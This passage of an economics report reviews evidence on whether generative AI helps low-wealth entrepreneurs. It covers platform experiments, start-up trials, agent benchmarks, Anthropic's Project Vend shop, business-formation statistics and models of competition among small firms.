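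Researchers in Chile are studying the earlier step of getting owners to use AI. *The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs* describes microenterprise owners, most of whom have no higher education or formal business training and hardly use AI. The researchers tell some of them what AI could do as a consultant or content writer, to test whether low expectations keep owners from using it. A companion trial, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), offers a short online course that introduces AI alongside basics such as marketing and stock control. It comes closest to testing whether owners can learn to tell good advice from bad, because the course teaches some of the business knowledge they would need to do so.

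## AI in place of hired help

The Kenyan adviser suggested actions, and the owner had to choose one and carry it out. AI can also do the work itself, such as writing a product listing, designing a flyer, coding a booking page, sorting receipts and answering customers at any hour. This is more like hiring someone than taking a course. In the Nigerian trial that compared the two, hired specialists improved firms' business practices, while training had little effect.

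The value of such a tool depends on who would have done the work without it. Owners who already pay someone for the work save money. A cleaner who spends five hours a week on quotes, invoices and messages gets some of those hours back. If the cleaner can sell all five at $25 an hour, they bring in about $540 a month. If customers are scarce, the cleaner gains free time but no income. In many very small businesses, nobody would have done the work.

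### Work that nobody was doing

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, which sells goods mostly from small businesses to buyers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven jobs and compared the results with those of its usual methods.

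| Job | Usual method | Effect of adding AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | Automatic message that nobody was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Describing products | Descriptions by people, often very short or missing | Sales up 2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | About 2,000 messages written by staff | Sales up 1.6%, possibly by chance |
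| Writing titles for Google advertisements | Titles written by people | Sales down 4.5%, possibly by chance |
| Contesting customers' demands to reverse a payment | Sellers, then outsourced workers | 15% higher success rate |
| Live chat with people who don't speak English | Agents in the Philippines using English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The last two results come from the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether they could be due to chance.

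AI raised sales most where customers had been getting no answers. The platform had too few staff to answer questions before a purchase, and Fang and colleagues note that many of its smaller sellers have the same problem. In another comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers who had the chatbot, with a person to take over when needed, spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though this difference is less certain.

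However, the chatbot raised sales by only about 27 cents for each customer who asked a question. A seller who gets 200 such questions a month would gain about $55 in sales, or $11 in profit at a 20% margin, which wouldn't cover a $20 subscription. Typical orders on the platform were around $27, and the chatbot led about 13 more people in every 1,000 to buy something. If that increase in buyers held for a furniture maker with $300 orders, 200 questions a month would add about $790 in sales and $160 in profit.

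Customers did not return goods more often or give lower ratings, as they might have if the more persuasive selling had misled them. Better product descriptions even reduced returns slightly. But the AI's advertising titles got fewer views and clicks, and Fang and colleagues suspect that the AI left out keywords that shoppers search for. A large platform can discover such a failure by testing more than a million products, but a solo owner with 30 products can't run that test and might not notice the problem.

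These experiments also suggest a way for low-wealth sellers to benefit from AI without knowing much about it. The platform chose the jobs, built the tools and tested them, so sellers didn't have to. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. The chatbot experiment covered only goods that the platform sold itself, so it didn't measure how much a small seller would earn from using a chatbot.

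### Beginners and set tasks

Inexperienced workers have often gained the most when AI helps with a task that someone else has chosen. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of customer-support staff in the Philippines and the United States. An AI tool suggested replies to customers and linked to the company's internal documents. Marsheck reports that performance improved most among less skilled staff, while the most skilled workers' answers got slightly worse. Fang and colleagues put the average productivity gain at about 15%.

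The company did not hand out the tool by lottery, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But Marsheck describes the same pattern elsewhere, with weaker consultants at Boston Consulting Group and less experienced software developers at large American companies gaining more from AI than their colleagues.

In customer support, the customer brings a problem, the company has documents that explain how to solve it, and the worker usually learns quickly whether the answer helped. A beginner can do much better with a good suggested reply, while an expert would have written something similar anyway. Business owners have some tasks like this, such as replying to a complaint or formatting an invoice. AI probably helps inexperienced owners a lot with these, but owners also have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

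### Five hundred start-ups with the same tools

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested how much it matters whether founders know where to use AI. They ran the trial with 515 young companies from around the world in an online start-up programme at INSEAD, a business school. Buteau reports in a summary, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, that every company received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software. Founders also had three hours of technical training a week, on topics such as building prototypes and setting up AI agents, and could compete for $100,000 in funding.

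The two groups differed only in their other classes. The 260 companies in the control group had an hour a week of standard lessons on entrepreneurship, such as how to identify customers. The other 255 spent that time on case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, rather than on learning to write better prompts. In one company, a single product manager could release new features without a team of engineers. Another had automated all eight steps of collecting money from customers.

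After ten weeks, the companies that had studied these cases had found 2.7 more uses for AI than the control group, an increase of 44%. They used it more than the control group for developing products and planning strategy, and about as much for research and drafting. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to have won paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue.

Both groups used AI, so the trial tested know-how and can't show how much AI itself helped or hurt the companies. It does show that access and technical training left a lot of potential gains unused. Kim and colleagues call the difficulty of finding where AI creates value the "mapping problem."

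The classes may also have helped in other ways, since a founder who studies a fast-growing company could copy its pricing or ambition as well as its use of AI. Kim and colleagues estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%, but this assumes the classes affected revenue only by leading founders to use AI more. The estimate also largely restates the classes' effect on revenue, since a 26% rise compounded over 2.7 extra uses comes to about 1.9 times the revenue.

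The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above. In the invented example of the market traders, a gain at the top could mean that the best traders had improved or that others had joined them, but here there is some evidence about which happened. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a newsletter commentary on the paper, reports that neither companies that were ahead at the start nor founders with technical backgrounds gained more than others. The effect on winning customers was larger among companies that had none at the start. The case studies may therefore have produced a few big successes among companies that had not looked especially promising.

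*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a company in the programme that went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring technical staff, using an AI system that classified work, checked compliance and priced bids. Another company, which provided field services, replaced the office jobs of dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collector with linked AI tools. This is the clearest case of AI in place of hired help, and many low-wealth workers know field services. On average, though, companies in the two groups wanted to hire about the same number of people, and the group with case studies had more revenue per planned employee.

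These founders also wanted 39.5% less money from outside investors. The difference was about $220,000, which implies that they still wanted around $340,000, and these were only the amounts they hoped to raise. Wanting less venture capital would not help a worker who has $10,000 in savings and needs a van.

The founders also differed from low-wealth workers in their starting position. More than half already had customers, and about a third had raised outside money. Their package of credits and software was worth more than the warehouse worker in the earlier examples earns in a year. Most were probably selling something that AI could help build, whereas AI can't do a caterer's cooking. The case studies would need to feature very different businesses to help caterers, and a trial with caterers might find much smaller effects.

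It is also too early to say how long the gains will last, because the results were measured after only ten weeks. The trial's registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), includes a check on whether each company is still operating six months after the programme. Some of the older programmes for new owners also had good early results that later disappeared.

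### Small firms in Europe

*Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) describes a Czech trial of AI Klub, a programme that taught small and mid-sized firms how to use AI. Of 307 firms that expressed interest, 168 entered the lottery. The researchers invited two groups of 56 to workshops and did not invite the remaining 56. At the workshops, which ran from October 2024 to February 2025, owners practised using tools such as ChatGPT and the design program Canva for marketing, sales, product development and finance.

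Marsheck reported that profits grew in the trained firms compared with the others, but didn't say by how much. Even with the two trained groups combined, a single survey of 168 firms could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the estimated gain among stronger owners in Kenya. The researchers also measured profits before the workshops, which helps, but small trials that find an effect tend to overstate it. The result is still encouraging, because these firms were much more like ordinary businesses than the start-ups were.

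Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% in European firms without reducing employment, but the gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. Firms got more from AI when they also invested in software, data and training, which take money or time that a solo owner may not have.

### How beginners can gain most and still earn least

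The results for individual tasks and for whole businesses seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because doing one task badly reduces the value of doing the others well. Suppose a shop's monthly sales equal $10,000 multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the owner's choice of products and one for the quality of the listings. If AI raises only the listings score, the same increase adds less to sales when the product score is low.

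| | New owner | Experienced owner |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of products | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Listings before AI | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Listings with AI | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sales before AI | $300 | $4,800 |
| Sales with AI | $600 | $5,400 |

The new owner's listings improve three times as much as the experienced owner's. The new owner's sales double, but that adds only $300 a month and leaves the new owner far from earning a living. The experienced owner's sales rise by only 12.5%, which adds $600 a month. A researcher who scored listings would therefore conclude that AI helps beginners most, even though the biggest dollar gains are at the top of the sales distribution.

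The same example shows why it can be worthwhile to use AI throughout a business. If the new owner also raised the first score from 0.1 to 0.2, sales would reach $1,200, four times the original figure. Kim and colleagues draw on a similar idea, the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. When each step depends on the others, improving one may help little until the others improve too.

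This example can explain why weaker owners gain fewer dollars, but not why they lost money in Kenya. AI that does a set task is probably safer for a struggling owner than AI that suggests a new strategy, because a better listing for a badly chosen product does little harm, while a failed discount loses money. This difference in risk shrinks as owners give AI larger jobs.

### Agents that finish whole projects

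An AI agent can work through a job in many steps, using ordinary software, and return a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. They included product designs, architectural plans, animated videos and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

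In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The index may understate how useful AI already is to a small business. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included many kinds of work besides writing, research and coding, which models already did relatively well. A leaflet and a price list for a small business are easier for AI to make than a 3D model of a ring.

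In other ways the index makes AI look more capable than it is. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work or dealing with people, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Each project came with a written brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because the tasks are so self-contained, even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital job. An owner often has to work out what to put in the brief, which can be harder than making the thing it describes.

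Agents can also be expensive. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had cost that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. Many attempts presumably cost less. At a 41.3% success rate, an acceptable result would cost at most about $360 under the same limit. Prices may well keep falling, but an owner who can't afford several failed attempts might still prefer a freelancer who will revise the work until it is right.

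There is much less evidence on agents that run a whole business. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sold online for $15. A second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter checks on costs, went considerably better.

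Those models are far behind today's, and Anthropic's staff were unusual customers who enjoyed testing the agent's limits. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The experiment still illustrates the difference between completing tasks and making a profit, because the agent could find suppliers and answer customers well while selling goods at a loss.

### Whether judgement stays scarce

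For now, owners who use AI to do work still need judgement to find uses for it, check the results and decide what to hand over. Some of these kinds of judgement are harder to acquire than others.

Finding uses for AI seems fairly easy to teach. Ten weeks of case studies changed how the start-ups used it, though their founders were unusually well prepared. In the learning experiment by Anand and Idan, diagrams showing how a subject's concepts fit together made people's results with AI less uneven. A checklist for a cleaning business (send the quote, confirm the booking, ask for a review, chase the payment) might have a similar effect, and the owner wouldn't have to discover each use alone.

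Checking the work is harder. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and compared its verdicts with people's. For one model, GPT-5.5, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of projects and people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge passed was not good enough for a client. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but an owner needs to know whether a particular piece of work is fit to send.

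GPT-5.5's work on one architectural project shows how easily an owner could miss a problem. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. An architect who opened the model would notice immediately, but someone selling architectural drawings without training might send the work to the client.

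Mistakes like this could make AI riskier for the people who save most by using it. An owner who could never afford a designer or bookkeeper probably knows less about how to check their work. Thinking Aides raises a similar concern about one of the start-ups, which used an AI agent as its clinical affairs specialist to plan medical trials. The concern is that no expert had checked the plan. Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks but did not measure how good the work was. An owner can limit the risk by starting with work they understand. A carpenter can tell whether a quote includes enough timber, but may not notice that a contract is unenforceable.

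Owners also differ in how much work they are willing to hand over to AI. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a study by Colaiacovo and Koning of 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. Some thought AI let them run much leaner companies, while others reported little or no saving in labour. The difference partly reflected how willing they were to delegate and how good they thought the AI was. Reluctance may be sensible for an owner with no savings, since one badly handled order could drive away a regular customer.

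AI itself may soon supply more of this judgement. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. This improved the results, even though AI judges were still too generous. If scores keep rising as quickly as they did in 2026, an owner may rarely need to check routine work. An agent with access to a shop's sales could also test two prices and keep the better one, which would help owners who can't tell whether a price cut worked. This would be hardest in the smallest shops, because the agent needs enough customers to tell a real difference from luck.

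Agents good enough to run a business would remove the owner's lack of skill as an obstacle, but customers would have less reason to buy from that owner, because they or anyone else could use the same agent for bookkeeping or product photographs. The owner would need something else that people will pay for, such as a licence, a van, a good reputation or the ability to fix a boiler. Some low-wealth workers already have one of these. An electrician who hates paperwork, for example, could do very well with an agent that handles it.

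## New businesses since ChatGPT, and competition among them

The number of new businesses has risen a lot in the United States and China in the four years since ChatGPT became available, as we would expect if cheap AI helps people start businesses. It is hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused, and harder still to tell whether the new owners had little money. The rise is also a problem for those owners, because they have to compete with one another for customers.

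### Applications in the United States

*Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Americans filed 501,609 applications to start businesses in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above 500,000. The monthly average in 2018 and 2019 was 292,344. Duprey calls AI the most likely reason for the increase, since a founder can now get first drafts of a website, advertisements and accounts for a monthly fee. The article doesn't test this explanation.

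The timing only partly fits the idea that AI tools drove the rise in business applications. Applications stood at 385,555 in January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, then grew by a third in eight months. AI tools were improving quickly at the time, but Duprey also points to low consumer confidence, which may lead people who still have jobs to set up a cheap business as a fallback.

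The kinds of business also raise doubts about how much of the increase AI caused. Williams (2026), writing for the US Small Business Administration, found that retail made up only a fifth of applications in 2025 but 65% of the increase over previous years. AI can help someone run an online shop, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) shows that retail applications fell by 30% that month, which accounted for more than the whole net drop in applications. AI did not become less useful to shopkeepers in February, so something else must have a large influence on these numbers.

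Only 6.8% of business applicants in October planned to pay wages, down from 7.7% in February. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) projects that 29,022 of September's 534,947 applications, or 5.4%, will lead to a business with employees within a year. That share has averaged 10.2% since 2005, according to the comparison site Finder.

Applications to start businesses that are likely to hire have still grown, but much more slowly than applications overall. Retail Insider's *U.S. Business Applications Most Likely to Hire Reach 1.72 Million* (2026) reports that between 2019 and the year to June 2026, applications that the Census Bureau considers likely to lead to hiring rose by 31%, to 1.72 million, while all applications rose by 72%, to 6.02 million. The likely employers' share therefore fell from about 37% to 29%. Even 29% may be too high, because the Bureau's "likely"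 group includes every restaurant and nearly every corporation, whatever its founder plans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing a Bank of America Institute analysis, reports that in January 2026 this group was 15.1% larger than a year earlier, but the number of applicants with explicit plans to hire was 4.4% smaller.

The projections could be wrong. As of February 2026, the Census Bureau had actual counts of new employers only for applications filed up to December 2022. The later figures come from a model, which may not yet reflect any change AI has made in how often applicants go on to hire. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, expects the recent rise in applications to produce real businesses, because applications have historically moved closely with the number of new private workplaces.

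AI is one possible reason for the lack of hiring. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, which uses the payroll company's data, reports that start-ups founded in 2024 in industries that use AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023. But when Gusto surveyed new owners for *2026 New Business Formation*, those who weren't planning to hire ranked AI low among their reasons and were more worried about costs and a shortage of customers. The investment firm Citadel Securities found that the median start-up at the earliest stage of outside funding fell from five employees to four one quarter after ChatGPT's release, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). Interest rates were also rising then, and one quarter is very little time for founders to reorganise their companies around AI.

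Applications also can't show whether a business without employees pays its owner better than a job.

### Industries that can use AI more

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) try to separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed after 2022. They used data on the work tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to estimate how much each occupation, and then each industry, can use AI. Software is near the top, while mining and delivery services are near the bottom. They then compared growth in new firms between the more exposed half of industries and the other half. More than half of all industries had practically no exposure, so the comparison is roughly between industries with some use for AI and those with none.

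Like the Taiwanese lottery study, this method removes whatever affected both groups equally. If new firms rose by 50% in exposed industries and by 25% in the others, the estimated effect of AI would be a 20% increase (1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2).

Bena and colleagues also estimated about 20%, using a commercial directory of American firms for 2020 to 2024. Their estimate from the Census Bureau's data on business applications was only 3.8%. The Census data probably blur the effect because they divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, but the gap is large enough to make the 20% figure rather uncertain.

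Neither figure means that AI raised the total number of new businesses by that much. Suppose each group would have had 100 new firms without AI, and AI leads ten founders to open a marketing agency instead of a café. The exposed group then has 110 new firms and the other has 90, a gap of 22%, but the total is still 200.

The researchers did rule out several other explanations. Before 2022, the two groups of industries showed no sign of diverging. The results held when the researchers left out 2020, allowed for how badly the pandemic had hit each industry, or measured exposure with data from Microsoft's chatbot. The share of start-ups that used or sold AI also rose fastest in the more exposed industries, which suggests that AI contributed to the growth.

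Layoffs could also explain the growth, since technology companies were cutting jobs around the time ChatGPT appeared. If so, more founders should have come from shrinking employers. Bena and colleagues found no increase in founders from these companies, but they did find an increase from fast-growing ones. This is fairly good evidence that opportunity drew these people into business, but it comes from LinkedIn profiles, which the researchers could match for only about a third of the start-ups in Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies.

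Almost all of the extra entry came from firms that started with fewer employees than was usual in their industry. In the Crunchbase data, start-ups in exposed fields had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year, from an average of 4.6. But there were enough extra firms that total employment in firms less than two years old still rose by about 7% more in exposed industries. Average earnings of employees in these firms also rose by about 5% more, though this may be a poor guide to what the owners made.

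Growth was also stronger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, which receive most venture capital, and in counties where few people already worked in the founder's industry. This is encouraging for workers far from the big technology centres, who have the most to gain if AI can replace some of the advice and contacts that founders get from living near others in their field.

The evidence is less encouraging for low-paid workers. After ChatGPT's release, a growing share of founders in exposed industries had worked in occupations that use AI heavily, and the number of AI skills on founders' profiles roughly doubled. These founders had slightly less education than earlier ones and were less likely to have been managers. But their previous pay did not fall relative to other founders', as would be expected if AI were bringing many low-paid workers into these industries. The share of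 women among them did not clearly change either.

Most of the Crunchbase companies are in information technology, so a new cleaning business would probably not appear there. Many also sell AI. Among start-ups founded since 2023 that Bena and colleagues could classify, 43% had products that depended on generative AI. Nearly 95% of all such start-ups relied substantially on models from other companies, such as OpenAI. If the supplier raises its prices or builds the same feature into its own chatbot, the start-up could lose its business.

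### Solo founders on Product Hunt

Product Hunt is a website where people launch apps and other digital products, and users vote for the ones they like. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Launches rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release and had nearly doubled from their 2022 level by 2025. Solo founders drove most of the increase. By 2025, their launches had grown almost 90% more than those of teams. The shift toward solo founders was largest in fields where teams had been more common, such as financial technology.

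The direction of the change is much clearer than its size, because the comparison group is teams, which can use AI too. If AI helped teams launch more products, the gap understates its effect on solo founders. If AI led people who would have formed teams to work alone, the gap overstates its effect, because each of them adds to the solo count and may reduce the team count.

The share of solo founders who didn't launch an update to their product within a year rose from 95.1% before ChatGPT to 97% afterwards. Kim, Kang and Song see this as a sign that people were testing ideas with little commitment. That seems right, but a founder can also improve an app without announcing it on Product Hunt, so the 97% is not a failure rate. Testing ideas cheaply and dropping the bad ones is a sensible way to start, especially for someone who can't afford an expensive mistake. Solo founders' products also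 became somewhat more distinctive, measured by how unusual their combinations of category labels were.

Teams nevertheless increased their share of the ten highest-ranked products each day from 50% to 53%, and the largest teams gained most. AI made it easier to launch a product, but with roughly twice as many products competing for those ten places and solo founders getting slightly fewer of them, the average solo founder's chance of reaching the top ten probably fell by more than half.

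A few solo founders have done very well. PYMNTS reports that Matthew Gallagher started the telehealth company Medvi at home in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees, and that it had $401 million in sales in its first full year. But one such company among millions of applications to start a business is very little evidence of how someone with $10,000 in savings would do.

Kim, Kang and Song caution that their results come from a single platform for software. A bad ranking there may not matter to an app with loyal users elsewhere, and people who launch software are an unusual group of founders.

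### Smaller firms in China

Cai and colleagues divided China into cells of about five square kilometres and counted the firms that registered in each between 2021 and 2024, 12.8 million in all. About 6% of the cells had produced at least one AI patent in the 2010s, which the researchers took as a sign that people there knew how to use AI. After ChatGPT's release, those cells gained about five more new firms each quarter than other cells in the same city. These extra firms made up 6% of all the firms that registered in China over the period.

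The researchers repeated the comparison using patents unrelated to AI, and the effect largely disappeared. This makes it less likely that they had simply picked out the more inventive or prosperous neighbourhoods. The official version of ChatGPT wasn't available in mainland China, but people reached it through workarounds, and Chinese companies soon released their own chatbots.

All of the increase came from small firms, those with registered capital below one million yuan (about $140,000). The cells with AI patents gained nearly eight more small firms a quarter but had fewer large ones. Even experienced founders started smaller firms than they had before. Retail and business services were among the fields that gained most, while construction and manufacturing gained little or shrank.

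Registered capital is an imperfect measure of size because it is the amount shareholders promise to put in. A new Chinese company law that took effect in July 2024 required them to pay it within five years, which gave founders a reason to promise less. The law applied everywhere, so it would explain the pattern only if founders in the AI neighbourhoods reacted more strongly than founders elsewhere.

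Cai and colleagues' evidence that AI made money and experience less important is also weaker than it first appears. The number of shareholders per firm fell by 1.4%, or about one fewer shareholder for every 47 firms. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by only 0.4 percentage points, from about 27%, though it fell by 2.5 points among small firms.

Most importantly for low-wealth workers, the researchers left out "individual industrial and commercial households", the category in which Chinese stallholders, small shopkeepers and other self-employed people usually register. The study is good evidence that more people set up small companies, but it doesn't cover the kind of business a poor worker would most likely open.

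### Which small businesses use AI

Many of the owners who could most use cheap help don't use AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payment data from 4.6 million firms with accounts at the bank. By December 2025, 26.1% of firms with employees had paid for an AI service at some point, compared with 15.3% of those without employees. It took more than six years for 10% of the firms that opened in 2019 to buy an AI service, but six months for 10% of those that opened in 2025.

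Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main reason firms without employees buy AI less often than firms with employees. Firms that began paying for AI in 2024 typically spent about $20 a month at first. Among firms with employees and less than $250,000 in revenue, 27.6% had bought AI, compared with 19% of firms with more revenue but no employees. JPMorganChase suggests that people who work alone have less time and fewer skills to set the tools up.

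Industry matters even more. About 39% of information firms and 30% of professional services firms had paid for AI, but only 8.9% of construction firms and 5.4% of transport and warehousing firms had. A warehouse worker who left to start a delivery or repair business would enter the part of the economy that uses AI least. These figures exclude free tools, so actual use is higher.

Surveys can include the use of free tools, but they show a similar gap. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox* uses a nationally representative 2025 survey of owners with fewer than ten employees. Only 8.4% of solo owners used AI, compared with 20% of those with employees. The solo rate is lower than JPMorganChase's figure for firms without employees, probably because the bank's customers are more established and the bank counts any firm that has ever paid for AI.

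Solo owners were no more likely than other owners to say they lacked technical skills, but 32% thought AI was irrelevant to their business, compared with 21% of owners with employees. Some may be right, since a fully booked house painter has little use for better advertisements. Among solo owners who used AI, 92% said it had helped, but these were people who had expected it to help and kept using it. In Kenya, weaker owners lost money with an AI adviser, and a survey of satisfied users could easily miss such losses.

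Having a website or social media page was the strongest predictor of AI use. Among owners with one, 19.3% used AI, compared with 2.8% of those without. Customers who find a business online create more of the work that AI does well, so AI may be of little use to owners who rely on word of mouth until they have a reason to go online.

Business owners from some disadvantaged groups are more likely to use AI. Latino owners were more than twice as likely as white owners to use it (24.8% against 10.3%), and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for education, income and industry. Black owners also seemed more likely than white owners to use AI, and men and women used it at similar rates. Owners who used AI reported more trouble with taxes, finding customers and getting finance, so some may have turned to it because they couldn't get help elsewhere.

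Among American firms overall, the largest are the most likely to use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a Census Bureau survey from around the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business, compared with 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services. A new bookkeeper or marketing consultant therefore competes with big firms that have the same tools and more staff to use them.

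### No record of founders' wealth

None of these datasets records how much money founders had before they started. The published Census figures divide applications by industry, place, type of company and hiring plans. Bena and colleagues have data on founders' previous jobs, schooling and estimated pay. Cai and colleagues have data on what shareholders promised to invest, not what they owned. Product Hunt lists the makers of each product, and JPMorganChase sees a business's payments only once it has an account. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's survey includes income but not wealth, and someone with a good income can have no savings.

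Nobody yet knows whether AI has raised the share of new owners who began with little money. The rise in small firms could come from more poor founders, but it could also come from well-paid professionals who decided they no longer needed an office or a partner.

Researchers could use official records to compare founders' wealth before and after 2022 in industries with more and less use for AI. The studies of lottery winners in Taiwan and Canada linked records of people's money to records of their businesses, and the Norwegian study did the same with share ownership. Researchers could also check whether the owners' total income rose, which would be a much better test of success than the number of new firms.

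### When everyone has the same tool

AI can make every business in a trade more productive and leave its owners no better off. An invented example of bookkeepers shows how. Suppose anyone in a town can become a bookkeeper, and they could all earn $20,000 a year in a job. A bookkeeper serves 40 clients and has fixed costs of $5,000 a year. If bookkeeping pays better than a job, more people take it up and the price falls. If it pays worse, some people leave and the price rises. The price settles where the two pay the same:

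price per client = (wage in a job + fixed cost) ÷ number of clients

This comes to ($20,000 + $5,000) ÷ 40, or $625 a year. Suppose an AI tool cuts the fixed cost to $1,000 and lets one person serve 60 clients.

| | Price per client | Clients | Owner's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $625 | 40 | $20,000 |
| First bookkeeper to use AI | $625 | 60 | $36,500 |
| Everyone uses AI | $350 | 60 | $20,000 |
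| Bookkeeper who still doesn't use AI | $350 | 40 | $9,000 |

The first person to use the tool does extremely well. Others then copy them and compete for clients until the price falls to $350 and the owners earn what they did before. Customers get the whole gain, which is $275 each per year. Some of those customers will be poor, and some will be small business owners who can now afford a bookkeeper, so they benefit, but bookkeeping doesn't become a route out of low-paid work.

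People who enjoy being their own boss would push the price down further. If enough of them would rather earn $17,000 from their own business than $20,000 in a job, the price falls to $300. Everyone who needs the money then has to compete with people willing to earn less.

The number of bookkeepers the town needs depends on how many clients there are. With 6,000 clients, it needs 150 bookkeepers before AI and 100 afterwards, so 50 people lose their businesses. If the lower price brings in another 3,000 clients, there is still work for all 150.

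The example is exaggerated, since bookkeepers differ and clients don't switch every time someone offers a lower price. An owner with a good reputation could keep some of the gain for years. AI may well weaken this protection, though, if customers can use their own tools to compare prices and check the work. Newcomers have the least protection because they don't yet have regular clients.

Only 8.4% of solo owners used AI in 2025, so early users in some trades could still earn a good deal before others catch up. A plumber who learned to use AI to send quotes within minutes might win customers from slower rivals for several years.

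### Trials that counted the competitors

In an ordinary trial, sales taken from a competitor can look like growth. Suppose training helps a stallholder win $10 a month in profit from the untrained stall next door. A trial comparing the two stalls would show a $20 gap, even though their combined profit has not changed.

Researchers use two lotteries to test whether helping some businesses hurts their competitors. The first decides which markets take part, and the second decides which businesses in those markets get help. They can compare businesses that got no help in the chosen markets with businesses in markets where nobody got help. If the first group does worse, the help is hurting competitors.

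Jing Cai and Adam Szeidl used this kind of design in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance* (2024), varying the share of firms offered a new loan across 78 local markets in China. Firms with access to the loans did much better, but their competitors lost about as much as those firms gained. The researchers couldn't detect any gain for the firms taken together, but they did find benefits for customers. This is close to what the bookkeeping example predicts. It also suggests that in the many trials of loans, grants and training that compared only neighbouring businesses, some of the gains may have come out of the control group's profits.

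The Kenyan course that combined business skills with lessons on gender had a better result, according to *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie and Puerto, 2021). The trained women introduced new products and served customers better, which drew more customers to their markets, and untrained women lost nothing. A village market can grow this way if people who used to travel to town, or go without, start buying locally.

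The difference between the two trials probably comes partly from how the businesses grew. A firm that uses a loan to offer a better deal on the same goods takes customers from its rivals, while one that sells something new can earn money that no other firm was earning. AI could have either effect. Answering customers' questions that used to go unanswered may create new sales, as it probably did on the shopping platform that Fang and colleagues studied. But discounts and advertising, which weaker Kenyan owners turned to after using an AI adviser, often just move customers from one shop to another. If rivals also cut their prices, every shop's margins shrink.

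Owners can also do better when their customers have more money. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a GiveDirectly programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen by lottery. Recipients spent much of the money locally, and nearby businesses earned more though they hardly increased their investment. Households that received nothing also spent more than similar households elsewhere, probably because they earned more from the extra trade. Prices barely rose, and the researchers estimate that each dollar given added about $2.50 to the local economy.

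Businesses could sell more without investing much because many had spare capacity. A shopkeeper who waits an hour between customers can serve twice as many without hiring anyone. This shopkeeper lacks customers with money to spend, and AI can't fix that by making the shopkeeper more efficient. The American owners in Gusto's survey who weren't hiring also worried about demand.

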